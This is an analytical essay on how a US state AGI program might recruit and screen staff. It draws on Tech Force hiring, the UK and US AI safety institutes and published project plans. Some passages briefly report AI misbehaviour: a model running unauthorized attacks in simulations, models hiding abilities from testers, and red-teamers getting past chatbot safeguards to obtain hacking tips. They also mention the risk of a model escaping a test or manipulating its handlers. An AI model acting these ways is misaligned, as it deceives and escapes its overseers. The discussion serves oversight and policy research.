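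The shortfall seems to come more from the agencies than from a lack of willing engineers. The Energy Department wanted ten developers but sought only two, partly because of its budget. It had more than 100 candidates for one post and about 175 for the other, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*. Officials have also blamed slow paperwork and the rule that ranks military veterans ahead of other qualified candidates. Pete Waterman, who directs a federal cloud-security program, complained about that rule on LinkedIn and was temporarily put on administrative leave because of his post. He had objected only to a hiring procedure, a much milder complaint than saying that a model is too dangerous to train.

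Slow hiring also changes who is left to hire. Suppose 100 people pass the tests and half of them have other good offers. If 20% of those with offers drop out each month, compared with 5% of the rest, about 13 of the first group and 37 of the second remain after six months. People with other good offers now make up about a quarter of the pool instead of half, even though the government never preferred weaker candidates. Kevin Hennecken, who leads Tech Force hiring, expressed the same worry in Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers*: "If you don't hire people quickly, you'll lose out on good talent." LawAI puts the usual wait for a security clearance at two to six months or more, and a state AGI program would probably need the strictest kind.

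### What the recruiters promise

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described War Force as "a call to action for patriotic forward-deployed engineers", according to Military Times. He said they would help ensure American military dominance "for generations to come". This pitch is aimed at patriots and would also appeal to hawks.

Other recruiting material for the same jobs is different. The War Force advertisement on USAJOBS is mostly about software integration and automated testing, and it offers recruits "CEO fireside chats" and a close view of policymaking. On the Department of War's *Build with us* page, the Pentagon's AI office asks for "builders who care about shipped capability, not policy decks." That would appeal to engineers who like finishing things, whatever they think of the military.

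Kupor prefers to talk about careers. He told a conference in June that the best pitch to technologists is work that's "not just good for the country, but it's also good for your career." He called the traditional promise of a decades-long government career the "worst pitch I've ever heard" for people under 30. Tech Force offers good experience and very little job security, so it could attract a different sort of person from the cautious civil servants in the Dutch and German studies.

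The recruiting drive also appeals to rivalry with other countries. The first Tech Force advertisement invited people to serve "American excellence and AI leadership", and Kupor's memo to agencies quoted an aim of winning "the global race for AI dominance". The advertisements would appeal less to a safety idealist, because neither lists testing AI models for dangerous abilities among the duties. LawAI suggested that adding such work might help to attract top talent.

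It's impossible to tell which of these messages worked, because War Force differs from the rest of Tech Force in its employer and clearance rules as well as its slogan, and there seem to be no public figures on how many people applied to it. The 2020 survey of AI professionals suggests that talk of foreign threats mostly encourages people who already like the Pentagon. OPM could test the messages by showing visitors to its website different versions of the same advertisement, much as Zambia's health ministry used different posters in different districts. With thousands of applicants, this test would give a far clearer answer than a trial on a few hundred AI researchers, though it would show what attracts software engineers rather than AI researchers.

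### The question about the president's priorities

A government can also screen for political agreement through its application form. OPM's hiring plan of May 2025 added four short essay questions to applications for all but the lowest-paid federal jobs, according to Lawfare. One asked how the applicant would further the president's executive orders and "policy priorities" in the job, and applicants were supposed to name one or two that were significant to them. The plan also called for a final interview to confirm, among other things, applicants' "commitment to American ideals".

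When three unions sued, Kupor replied that the essays were optional and that "hiring decisions cannot consider political or ideological beliefs", as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring* reported. But the unions later told the court that applicants couldn't skip the question, according to Government Executive (2026).

On September 11, 2026, federal judge George O'Toole in Boston ordered the government to stop asking the question. By then, more than 70,000 job postings had included it, the unions' lawyers said, according to Raymond's *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants*. O'Toole thought the unions would probably show that the government had no legitimate interest in applicants' political beliefs. He didn't stop agencies from considering the answers they already had (Wagner 2026, *Judge halts 'favorite EO'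 question on federal job applications*). Four days later, the question was still in at least 38 live advertisements, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Defies Judge Over 'Loyalty' Test for New Goons*. The headline is openly hostile, but the advertisements were public. Some of them came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, whose head now runs the Super Intelligence Force.

It isn't clear whether Tech Force applicants had to answer the question. Their jobs are well above the minimum pay grade at which the plan required it, and both advertisements repeat the plan's request for people "passionate about the ideals of our American republic". But the application questions are on a separate form, so the advertisements don't show whether this one was included.

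The question could affect who applies even if no manager reads the answers. A union member said under oath that she was "afraid" an honest answer would "hurt her application", according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*. If 1,000 potential applicants were split evenly between supporters and opponents of the president's priorities, and the question put off 10% of supporters and 40% of opponents, 450 supporters and 300 opponents would apply. Supporters would then make up 60% of applicants before any screening began.

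Contract officers did somewhat worse work under presidents they opposed, which is a practical reason to want staff who agree with the president. Two-year terms can secure some of that agreement without a test of opinion, because everyone who had started by mid-November 2026 can finish before the next president takes office in January 2029.

An applicant could also support a president without wanting to race a rival to AGI. One who worried about dangerous AI could have honestly named Trump's 2026 executive order on AI security as the one that mattered most to her. But in a state AGI program, a question about the president's AI policy could screen for views on speed and risk much more directly, particularly if the president had already said he wanted to go faster.

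### The staff who left

The government began recruiting after losing many technologists. Nearly 20,000 federal IT workers had left under the Trump administration by June 2026, and the net loss after new hires was about 16,700, according to Federal News Network. The 500 engineers at work in November equal 3% of that net loss, and the full 1,000 would equal 6%. The Pentagon lost about 7,600 IT employees, according to Military Times, and War Force set out to recruit hundreds.

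So attrition has probably changed the government's technical workforce more than Tech Force has, though it's harder to say in which direction. Payments to leave are most attractive to people who can easily find another job, which would leave behind those with weaker options. But the government also fired probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires, and closed whole teams regardless of how good their members were. One of these teams, 18F, helped agencies build digital services and was shut in March 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

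Many of these people had presumably chosen public service over a better-paid job at a technology company, so they are some of the patriots a state program would be most likely to recruit, but they might not return to government. Friends who heard how their jobs ended might also want more than a slogan before leaving a good job, especially for a program that the next president could cancel.

### Whether the recruits had better offers

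Tech Force's coding test and interviews eliminated around nine in ten of the 10,000 applicants. Unless most of those applicants were very weak, this suggests that the engineers who accepted its temporary government jobs are capable, rather than mostly people companies didn't want. But Tech Force tests for competent software engineering, and someone could pass easily and still be far from good enough for a frontier laboratory.

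Most of the recruits are also early in their careers, so a low salary elsewhere might reflect their age more than their talent. If a 24-year-old could earn $120,000 at a company and Tech Force pays her $150,000, she would accept even if she felt no patriotism or fear of China and would give up $25,000 a year to avoid government work. Her outside option is weak now, but it might be excellent in five years.

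If companies are hiring few junior programmers, even very able graduates have poor alternatives to government work. A program that recruits then could get engineers who are better than usual but care less about its mission, and some would leave as soon as companies started hiring again.

The experienced managers would be a better test, because they have good jobs to return to. Kupor hoped companies would lend about 100, but the first wasn't due to start until around the beginning of June. The delay could mean that few wanted to come, or just that their paperwork was as slow as everyone else's.

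OPM has published counts of candidates and hires, but apparently nothing on their previous employers, experience or reasons for joining. Agencies may already have some useful data, because Kupor's memo told them to record how many candidates turned down an offer. If many of those candidates joined companies instead, the pool included people with good alternatives, and those who accepted could be compared with those who refused. Otherwise the best evidence will come in 2028, when the first recruits finish their two years and the partner companies decide whether to hire them.

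## Government AI safety institutes: what drew safety researchers into the state

Unlike Tech Force, two much smaller government bodies, one British and one American, recruit people to look for dangerous abilities in frontier models. Both became AI safety institutes in November 2023, and their governments dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. They are the best evidence so far on whether safety idealists will work for a state and what happens when the state changes the purpose of the job.

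### How Britain hired

According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute began with a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. That year his government set up a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Now called the AI Security Institute, it tests whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, and whether they can manipulate people.

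The AI Security Institute's senior staff came from the places a state AGI program would want to recruit from. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the institute. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in an older description on its website.

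Pay can't be the main attraction for people with offers from frontier laboratories. Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), which is high for a civil servant and includes a special allowance for technical talent on top of ordinary government pay. The New York Times reported that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, though it gave no count.

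Most of them probably gave up less than that. In the invented pool of 1,000 researchers, about 2% of safety idealists would leave a $1 million job for one that paid $200,000. At that rate, the institute would need more than 4,000 idealists earning $1 million to hire 100 of them, and there almost certainly aren't that many. Real idealists may value the work far more than the example assumes. But the institute also hires from universities and intelligence agencies, where £145,000 would be a large raise for most researchers. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He is 25, so he may have given up a very good salary but probably not a fortune in shares.

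Hogarth's sacrifice is easier to document. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was heading for $900 billion. A $100,000 stake at the first valuation would have been worth as much as $22 million at the second, before allowing for new shares issued in between. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," Hogarth said. He said he did it because he believed in getting the technology right and thought the government had a role to play.

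### What the institute offered instead of money

The AI Security Institute's recruiters talk a lot about influence. Its *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a job advertisement from early 2026, promised "direct lines to No. 10" and described governments as critical for advanced AI going well. The promise has some substance, since Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. Elsewhere the institute tells applicants that its unique structure lets it "operate like a startup", which might reassure people who want to influence a government but dread working in one.

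The institute also offers computing power and early access to models. University safety researchers usually have to study models that companies have already released. The institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). In April 2026 it was the only government organization outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from the public because of its ability to find security flaws.

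Companies provide that access under voluntary agreements, and in September the institute disclosed that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, a later version. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October the British AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Even when companies cooperate fully, they don't tell the institute's researchers how they train their top models, so a researcher who wanted to study training would learn more at a company.

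Staff at the AI Security Institute can publish some of their work, which matters to people who might otherwise have stayed at a university. Adam Beaumont, the institute's director, listed a *Science* paper on AI persuasion, with more than 76,000 participants, among the institute's achievements for 2025. In September 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute keeps a lot of other research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Researchers who joined therefore accepted some secrecy, but not the near-total secrecy that a classified AGI program might require.

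None of this proves that the staff are idealists. Hogarth's explanation is plausible because he gave up so much, but he is one of the founders, and no public survey covers the other staff's reasons for joining. An engineer might join mainly to see new models early, or because a year or two in government would help her get a job at Anthropic.

### The American institute's smaller budget

The US institute started at about the same time with much less money. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency best known for measurement and technical standards. Its budget was $10 million in fiscal year 2026, unchanged from the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British institute spends about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.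 If each employee cost $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computers.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in private companies. He wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty", a phrase people also use for the British institute. A House bill would double the center's budget to $20 million, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the center needed about $100 million.

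Some of the resistance to safety researchers came from inside NIST. In March 2024, VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about human extinction from AI, would damage the institute's objectivity. The Commerce Department named him the institute's head of AI safety the next month.

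If the report is right, recruiting one safety idealist could have driven out some existing staff. NIST's scientists had their own mission, to measure things accurately and stay neutral, and they might have seen a newcomer with strong beliefs about catastrophe as a threat to it. A state AGI program that took over an existing government laboratory could face the same conflict. Staff who had chosen a quiet scientific agency might object to the safety researchers, the hawks, or both.

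### Collin Burns's few days in office

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, much like some of Britain's hires. The department replaced him within days.

There are two accounts of why Burns was removed. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted a department official who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. But MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a Washington Post report that officials removed him after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributed his removal to his ties to the company and said he lasted four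 days. The second account is believable given the administration's dispute with Anthropic, and the official one doesn't contradict it.

Burns was willing to work for this administration, so his removal is a case of screening, not sorting. It could still affect sorting later, because other researchers can see what happened to him. Suppose a researcher values the satisfaction of a two-year government post at $100,000 a year more than the pay she would give up. If officials dismissed her in the first week, she would lose $500,000 over the six months it took to find another job. She would accept the post if she thought the chance of dismissal was 20%, but not if she thought it was 30%. People from Anthropic would probably put the chance higher than other applicants would.

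Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By November the center still had no permanent leader. It had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

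### From safety to security in Britain

Most idealists in the invented pool stayed away once the government dropped the safety mandate. But neither institute is a clean test of this, because both governments kept some safety work and they made different changes.

When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, describes this as a move away from existential risk and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) toward nearer-term threats such as cyberattacks, fraud and child exploitation. It also mentions a new team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

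But the institute kept working on alignment. During 2025 it expanded its alignment tests and studied how to detect models that hide their abilities from testers. It also agreed to work with Google DeepMind on monitoring models' chains of thought. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants from an alignment research fund, which it and its partners had increased to £27 million. So the institute seems to have added security work to its safety research, though we can't tell from a list of projects how much staff time went to each.

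The new name may also have mattered little to the people already there. A researcher who joined because she feared that AI would help terrorists make a virus could do the same work at a security institute. Most of these specialists probably hadn't come mainly to work on bias or freedom of speech, the topics the government ruled out. Someone who had joined to study how AI treats minorities would have had much more reason to leave.

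After the change, the AI Security Institute still sought safety specialists, advertising for people with experience in alignment tests or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The advertisements don't show who applied. The clearest difference in an actual recruit was the choice of Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director in the autumn of 2025. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, his appointment seemed to cement the focus on national security. But ministers and senior officials choose the director, so his appointment doesn't prove that different researchers were applying.

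Beaumont wrote that the staff grew during 2025, but growth can hide departures. An institute that began a year with 60 researchers, lost 15 because they disliked its new purpose and hired 55 others would end the year with 100, and its website would list only those 100.

### What changed in the United States

The American change of purpose was more explicit. When the Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He said the renamed institute would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure. A safety researcher could reasonably wonder what would happen if her test results made an American company look bad.

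Staff had other reasons to leave before the renaming. Four months earlier, in February 2025, there were fears that the administration's cuts would cripple the institute. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already announced her departure. She praised the staff's expertise and didn't publicly complain about a change of mission.

Four directors of the two bodies have left since the start of 2025. The public record doesn't show that any of them resigned over the change of purpose.

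| Director | Institute | Left | What is known about the departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | US | February 2025 | Announced it soon after the change of president, before the new name |
| Oliver Ilott | UK | Autumn 2025 | Promoted to a more senior government post on AI |
| Collin Burns | US | April 2026 | Removed within days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | US | July 2026 | Resigned three months after taking over |

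Fall was a science administrator who arrived ten months after the renaming, so his resignation is weak evidence of how safety researchers reacted to it. Less senior people also left the American center, but the Associated Press didn't report how many, or why. Some may have left over the new mission, but others could have left because of insecure jobs, low pay or the lack of a settled director, which were either existing problems or arose at about the same time as the new mission.

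The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why. Officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. Critics worried the center might soften its findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought closer contact with the president could bring it more attention and money.

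The former officials spoke to the Associated Press anonymously because they feared repercussions for people still at the center. This is some evidence that staff there don't feel free to object, though it comes from people who have left. The loss of publication might matter more to a safety idealist than the new name, because if officials ignore an unpublished report, outsiders can't ask what happened to its findings.

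### Testing a model and building one

Britain may show that a government can hire safety idealists, but only to test models, a job many of them would find easier to accept than building AGI. An evaluator can believe AGI is extremely dangerous and still think testing it does no harm, since a company will train the model whether or not she takes the job. An engineer who speeds up the next training run may think she is making the danger worse. So the people who would stay out of an AGI program because they expect a catastrophe might be the keenest to join a testing institute.

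The two jobs also reward different behavior. Davies's team gets credit for making a model misbehave. In one test, they took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The same discovery would delay a team with a deadline to finish a model. Someone who enjoys finding faults would do well on the first team but might become unpopular on the second, whatever she thought about AGI.

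Institute testers can also object more easily because the model belongs to somebody else. When the British institute criticizes an OpenAI model, its director isn't admitting his own mistake. Sunak said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but a state AGI program with only internal testers would be marking its own. Its testers would report problems to the people who had promised the president a model by a certain date. Woodruff was in roughly the same position at Livermore.

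Testing doesn't suit every idealist. The British institute has no regulatory power, so it can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Companies use its findings to improve their safeguards, which makes their models safer but may also help them win customers. A researcher who refused to help the industry at all might turn down the job, just as physicists refused Star Wars grants for harmless research. A researcher who wanted to decide whether a training run should go ahead would have more influence inside an AI laboratory, if its managers listened to her.

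The work can also attract hawks and patriots. Looking for ways a model could help foreign hackers is ordinary national security work, and several of the institute's staff came from intelligence agencies. The move toward security may have made the job more attractive to such people without making it less attractive to idealists. That would change the mix of staff even if nobody resigned.

### What a development program could copy

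Some of Britain's methods would be fairly easy to copy. A state AGI program could pay more than normal government salaries, give staff plenty of computing power and hire a few respected researchers first, so that others would know whom they would be working with. It could offer two-year tours of duty to people who didn't want a government career. It could also fund alignment research at universities, as the British institute does, to get help from people who would never join.

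Beaumont described his staff as coming from around the world, and Davies, who leads one of the institute's most sensitive teams, is an American working for the British government. A US program with strict clearance rules couldn't easily put a 25-year-old foreigner in a similar post. It would also have trouble publishing some of its research. It might release some general safety methods, but a report on how its own model escaped from a test could help a rival or embarrass the president.

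The British institute's independence from the companies it tests would be its hardest feature to copy in a program that builds models. A government could get some of the benefit by having a separate institute, with its own budget and director, test the program's models. Safety idealists might find the program more acceptable if they trusted the testers. But many might prefer to join the institute, where they could look for dangers without helping to build AGI, so the program would have to compete with it for the same people.

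## Staffing in the published plans for a state AGI project

In the published plans and scenarios for a state AGI program, researchers mostly come from existing laboratories rather than through advertised jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project" (2024), that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing companies. A few hundred core researchers would then move to a secure site. He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, so the researchers might never become government employees.

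*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers and former special forces operators. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists doubted that the government could run a superintelligence project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore recommended a partnership in which companies do the research and a government department supervises security and control of the AI.

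In AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, advisers from the technology industry talk the president out of nationalizing a company called OpenBrain. After China steals one of its models, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumed that the government had centralized AGI development and asked how to make the result less dangerous. She took no position on whether the government should centralize it.

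| Plan or scenario | Who does the research | Who stays out | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | A few hundred people from merged laboratories | Anyone who fails "extreme vetting" | No channel described |
| Harris and Harris | Laboratory staff, including some foreigners | Anyone who fails new background checks | Report to project leaders or overseers, with legal protection |
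| AI 2027, early 2027 | A small group at one company, with thousands of AI copies | Nearly everyone outside that group | Argue, but the burden of proof is on the objector |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Laboratory staff, possibly drafted | People without clearances, though some could work on a separate project | Briefly stop a training run, or take a dispute to a panel |

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security, according to Harris and Harris. But his chapter is mainly about who should command the project, and he proposes no formal way for researchers to object to a command.

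Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, opposed a US national project and preferred an international agreement to halt the most dangerous work. They rated the project's risk of misuse as low, because the government could restrict access to dangerous models, but rated the risks of war, losing control of the AI and locking in a bad regime as high. Their research questions include how a national project could recognize that its strategy was too dangerous. That is partly a staffing problem, because people who agree with Barnett and Scher would mostly refuse to join.

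### What the plans offer researchers

Aschenbrenner told researchers that if they were called on to join, they would have a duty to serve the free world. He also thought the social life might not be so bad, since the same small circle would still spend its weekends talking about AI. He ended with "See you in the desert, friends." This would appeal to patriots and hawks, and perhaps to researchers who enjoy their colleagues' company.

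Harris and Harris expected a remote site and close surveillance to deter some researchers. But they suspected that many of the best researchers would come anyway, because these people consider the work a calling and wouldn't want to be left behind. Any of the four kinds of recruit could have this motive. Rotblat heard something similar at Los Alamos, where the scientists' most common reason for staying was curiosity. If most of the staff joined for this reason, they would hold a wide range of views on China and safety, but few would want to resign over either.

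Some evidence suggests that laboratory staff would welcome a government takeover. On a tour of one laboratory, a researcher took one of the Harrises aside and asked them to recommend nationalizing frontier research, and he wasn't the only person to suggest it. But people who approach visiting investigators aren't a random sample, and they might want the government to take charge without wanting to work for it.

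Harris and Harris also discussed the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI with 12 current or former laboratory researchers, whose estimates typically ranged from 10% to 80%. Researchers with a financial interest in the laboratories didn't give noticeably different answers from the rest, though only a very large difference would have been visible among 12 people. Some people who expect a catastrophe evidently take jobs at the companies that might cause one.

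### Hiring people or taking over their employers

When the government takes over a laboratory, some people who would never have applied for a government job stay because of their unvested shares, their friends at work and the nuisance of looking for another job. For example, suppose the invented pool of 1,000 researchers all work at one laboratory, and the government takes it over, keeps the safety mandate and pays everyone $700,000. Suppose also that the shares, friends and inertia are worth a total of $300,000 a year to each person who stays.

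| Group | In the pool | Join a new agency | Stay after a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security hawks | 100 | 75 | 95 |
| Patriots | 250 | 92 | 187 |
| Safety idealists | 150 | 55 | 112 |
| Indifferent, including those with weak outside options | 500 | 120 | 246 |
| Total | 1,000 | 342 | 640 |

The takeover keeps almost twice as many people as a new agency would attract, and they resemble the pool more closely. Hawks make up 15% of the staff, compared with 22% at a new agency. There are twice as many idealists, but their share is nearly the same because many patriots and indifferent researchers stay too.

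But 298 of the 640 would never have applied. If their shares vest after two years and their friends leave, the extra $300,000 disappears and those 298 would rather leave too. The staff would then be the same as the new agency's. In this example, a takeover only delays sorting, unless the government uses the two years to change people's minds or improve the job.

It could also make leaving harder. Aschenbrenner listed "reduced freedom to leave" among the security measures he expected, but did not explain what that would mean in practice. Harris and Harris cited reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had required some employees to hand in their passports. If an American program found a legal way to stop people from resigning, it would retain the 298, including 57 idealists.

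A government could also weaken researchers' alternatives to joining its program. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, might allow the government to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Researchers who turned down the program would then have to find a different kind of work. Whether the courts would accept this use of the Act is uncertain, especially without a vote in Congress.

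Suppose this cuts what most of the pool could earn elsewhere from $1 million to $400,000, while people with weak outside options could still earn $300,000. A new agency paying only $200,000 would then attract about 370 people instead of 51. Hawks would make up 23% of them, down from 31%, so a government could hire a large and fairly mixed staff on a civil servant's salary. But the example leaves out resentment, and idealists who thought the government had forced them into the job might value it much less than volunteers would.

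Even a takeover involves some recruitment. In AI 2027, the researchers stay and the government sends in its own people to guard them. These guards would come from the armed forces and intelligence agencies, where patriots are probably common and hawks may be too. If they also decided who could see which results, a laboratory with only 15% hawks among its researchers could have a much higher share among the people in charge, and a survey of the whole staff would not show the difference.

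### Clearances and citizenship

Applicants from either route would then be screened. Harris and Harris described the vetting and monitoring they considered normal for a project that might produce weapons of mass destruction. Investigators would ask applicants detailed questions about their relatives and past travel and check the answers against other sources. Once hired, staff would be monitored continuously and would hand over their own phones and laptops for review.

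A strict citizenship rule could exclude a large part of the workforce, but nobody seems to have published how large. One senior researcher told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers at frontier laboratories were born abroad, and that a fairly high share of employees were Chinese nationals. These are one person's estimates, and the first includes immigrants who have become US citizens, who can get clearances. If, for example, 55% of researchers were born abroad and two in five of those have become citizens, the rule would exclude about a third of researchers.

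To avoid losing all these people, Harris and Harris proposed a large expansion of Limited Access Authorizations, which help the US national laboratories hire foreign talent. That would keep some of the foreign researchers. But a researcher who needed the program's support for her access, and perhaps for her visa, would have more to lose from an argument with the director than a citizen would.

A citizenship rule might also change the mix of views among the staff. Non-citizens have less reason to feel patriotic about the United States, so they may be rarer among patriots and hawks. Suppose 15% of those two groups are non-citizens, compared with 45% of everyone else. The rule would then reduce the 640 people who stayed after the takeover to about 437. Hawks and patriots together would rise from 44% of the staff to 55%, and idealists would fall from 18% to 14%, without any investigator asking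 anyone about AI.

These percentages are invented, and the real effect could go the other way for some groups. Harris and Harris warned that the Chinese government pressures people, including some US citizens of Chinese origin, through their relatives in China, so vetting for family ties would exclude citizens as well as foreigners. Some of those excluded may have left China because they disliked its government, and they could be among the most hawkish people in the pool. There appear to be no published data comparing the views of AI researchers who could get a clearance with those who couldn't. The closest evidence is the small 2020 survey, in which the people put off by clearance requirements were mostly those who liked Pentagon work.

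Investigators might screen for values more directly if they treated certain beliefs as a security problem. Harris and Harris wrote that most AI laboratories dislike serious security measures, sometimes because of "transhumanist or other ideologies". (Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities far beyond present limits.) They were explaining why laboratories leak, and didn't propose rejecting anyone for such beliefs. But an investigator who read this could easily become suspicious of an applicant who talked a lot about superintelligence, as many safety idealists do.

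Their proposal for faster checks carries a similar risk. They thought the ordinary Top Secret clearance process was too slow and ignored useful information, so they wanted private firms to do the checks. An executive order would protect laboratories from wrongful termination lawsuits when they dismissed people who failed. A manager who found a safety researcher annoying could then have her rechecked, and if she failed, she might not learn why.

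### Safeguards when almost everyone agrees

Aschenbrenner gave an example of a decision a program might face. Tests of whether the AI is under control give ambiguous results, and a three-month delay would help to clarify them. But new intelligence suggests that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead with it. Suppose 95% of the staff think the program should go on. The safeguards would then depend on very different people from one plan to the next.

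Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a dissent channel that has to resolve disputes, whereas some agencies only promise to read complaints. She modeled it on the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. Employees there who think a plant is unsafe can take the case to a three-person panel, ideally made up of experts from outside their chain of command. In the AGI program, employees could stay anonymous by having a surrogate present their case, and they could appeal if they lost.

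Such a channel needs only one person to use it. If each safety idealist has a 10% chance of reporting a given problem, 55 idealists will almost certainly produce at least one report, and 14 will produce one about 77% of the time. With three idealists, the chance falls to 27%. With about that few, anonymity also fails, because everyone can guess who complained. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested drawing the panel from the program's internal auditors. If the auditors were recruited and vetted in the same way as the rest of the staff, they might hear the complaint but reject it.

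Current law wouldn't protect a dissenter very well. The federal Office of Special Counsel says it is "untested" whether existing whistleblower protections cover dissent channels. A contractor can get protection for reporting a "substantial and specific danger", but it's hard to show that the danger of an AI catastrophe is specific before the catastrophe happens. Hastings-Woodhouse favored a rule that would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That rule would encourage doubters to come forward, but it would help only if the program had hired some.

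A duty to report works better in a uniform staff, because it also applies to people who aren't worried. Harris and Harris recommended one. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted the program to report test results on a fixed schedule, after every large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed any ability on a set list. A hawk who considered a failed test meaningless would still have to report it, but he might choose an easier test next time or describe the result as a success with minor problems. Livermore's managers reported regularly on the X-ray laser and were still too optimistic.

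Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. A single contact person would carry out the order and avoid talking to the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A lone objector could therefore stop a run, but after about an hour she would have to justify the pause to the risk and compliance teams, and then to more senior people. In a program full of hawks, the run would probably restart within hours.

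Whether it stayed stopped would depend on a civilian board of technical experts. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the board would have legal power to block the training or internal use of a major new model. The builders would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. In AI 2027, OpenBrain takes the opposite approach. Its methods seem to work, so it places the burden of proof "on any naysayers", and development continues if nobody objects. The board's rule is the best of these safeguards for a staff that agrees about everything, because a lack of objections isn't enough for approval.

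The supermajority requirement also makes a risky run easier to block. Suppose a president appoints all five members of the board, and each has an independent 30% chance of being willing to block the run. If approval takes three votes, at least three members must be willing to block it, and the chance of that is 16%. If approval takes four votes, two are enough, and the chance rises to 47%.

A president who wanted speed could still try to appoint five enthusiasts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested copying the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where the Senate confirms members and no more than three of the five can belong to the same party. But Republicans and Democrats can easily agree about racing China, so requiring real knowledge of catastrophic AI risks might do more to bring in different opinions. She cited a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about such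 risks, and their familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how they judged the danger. Choosing members for their knowledge would therefore also select for certain beliefs about the danger, which is useful if the staff believe something different, though the director might call it bias.

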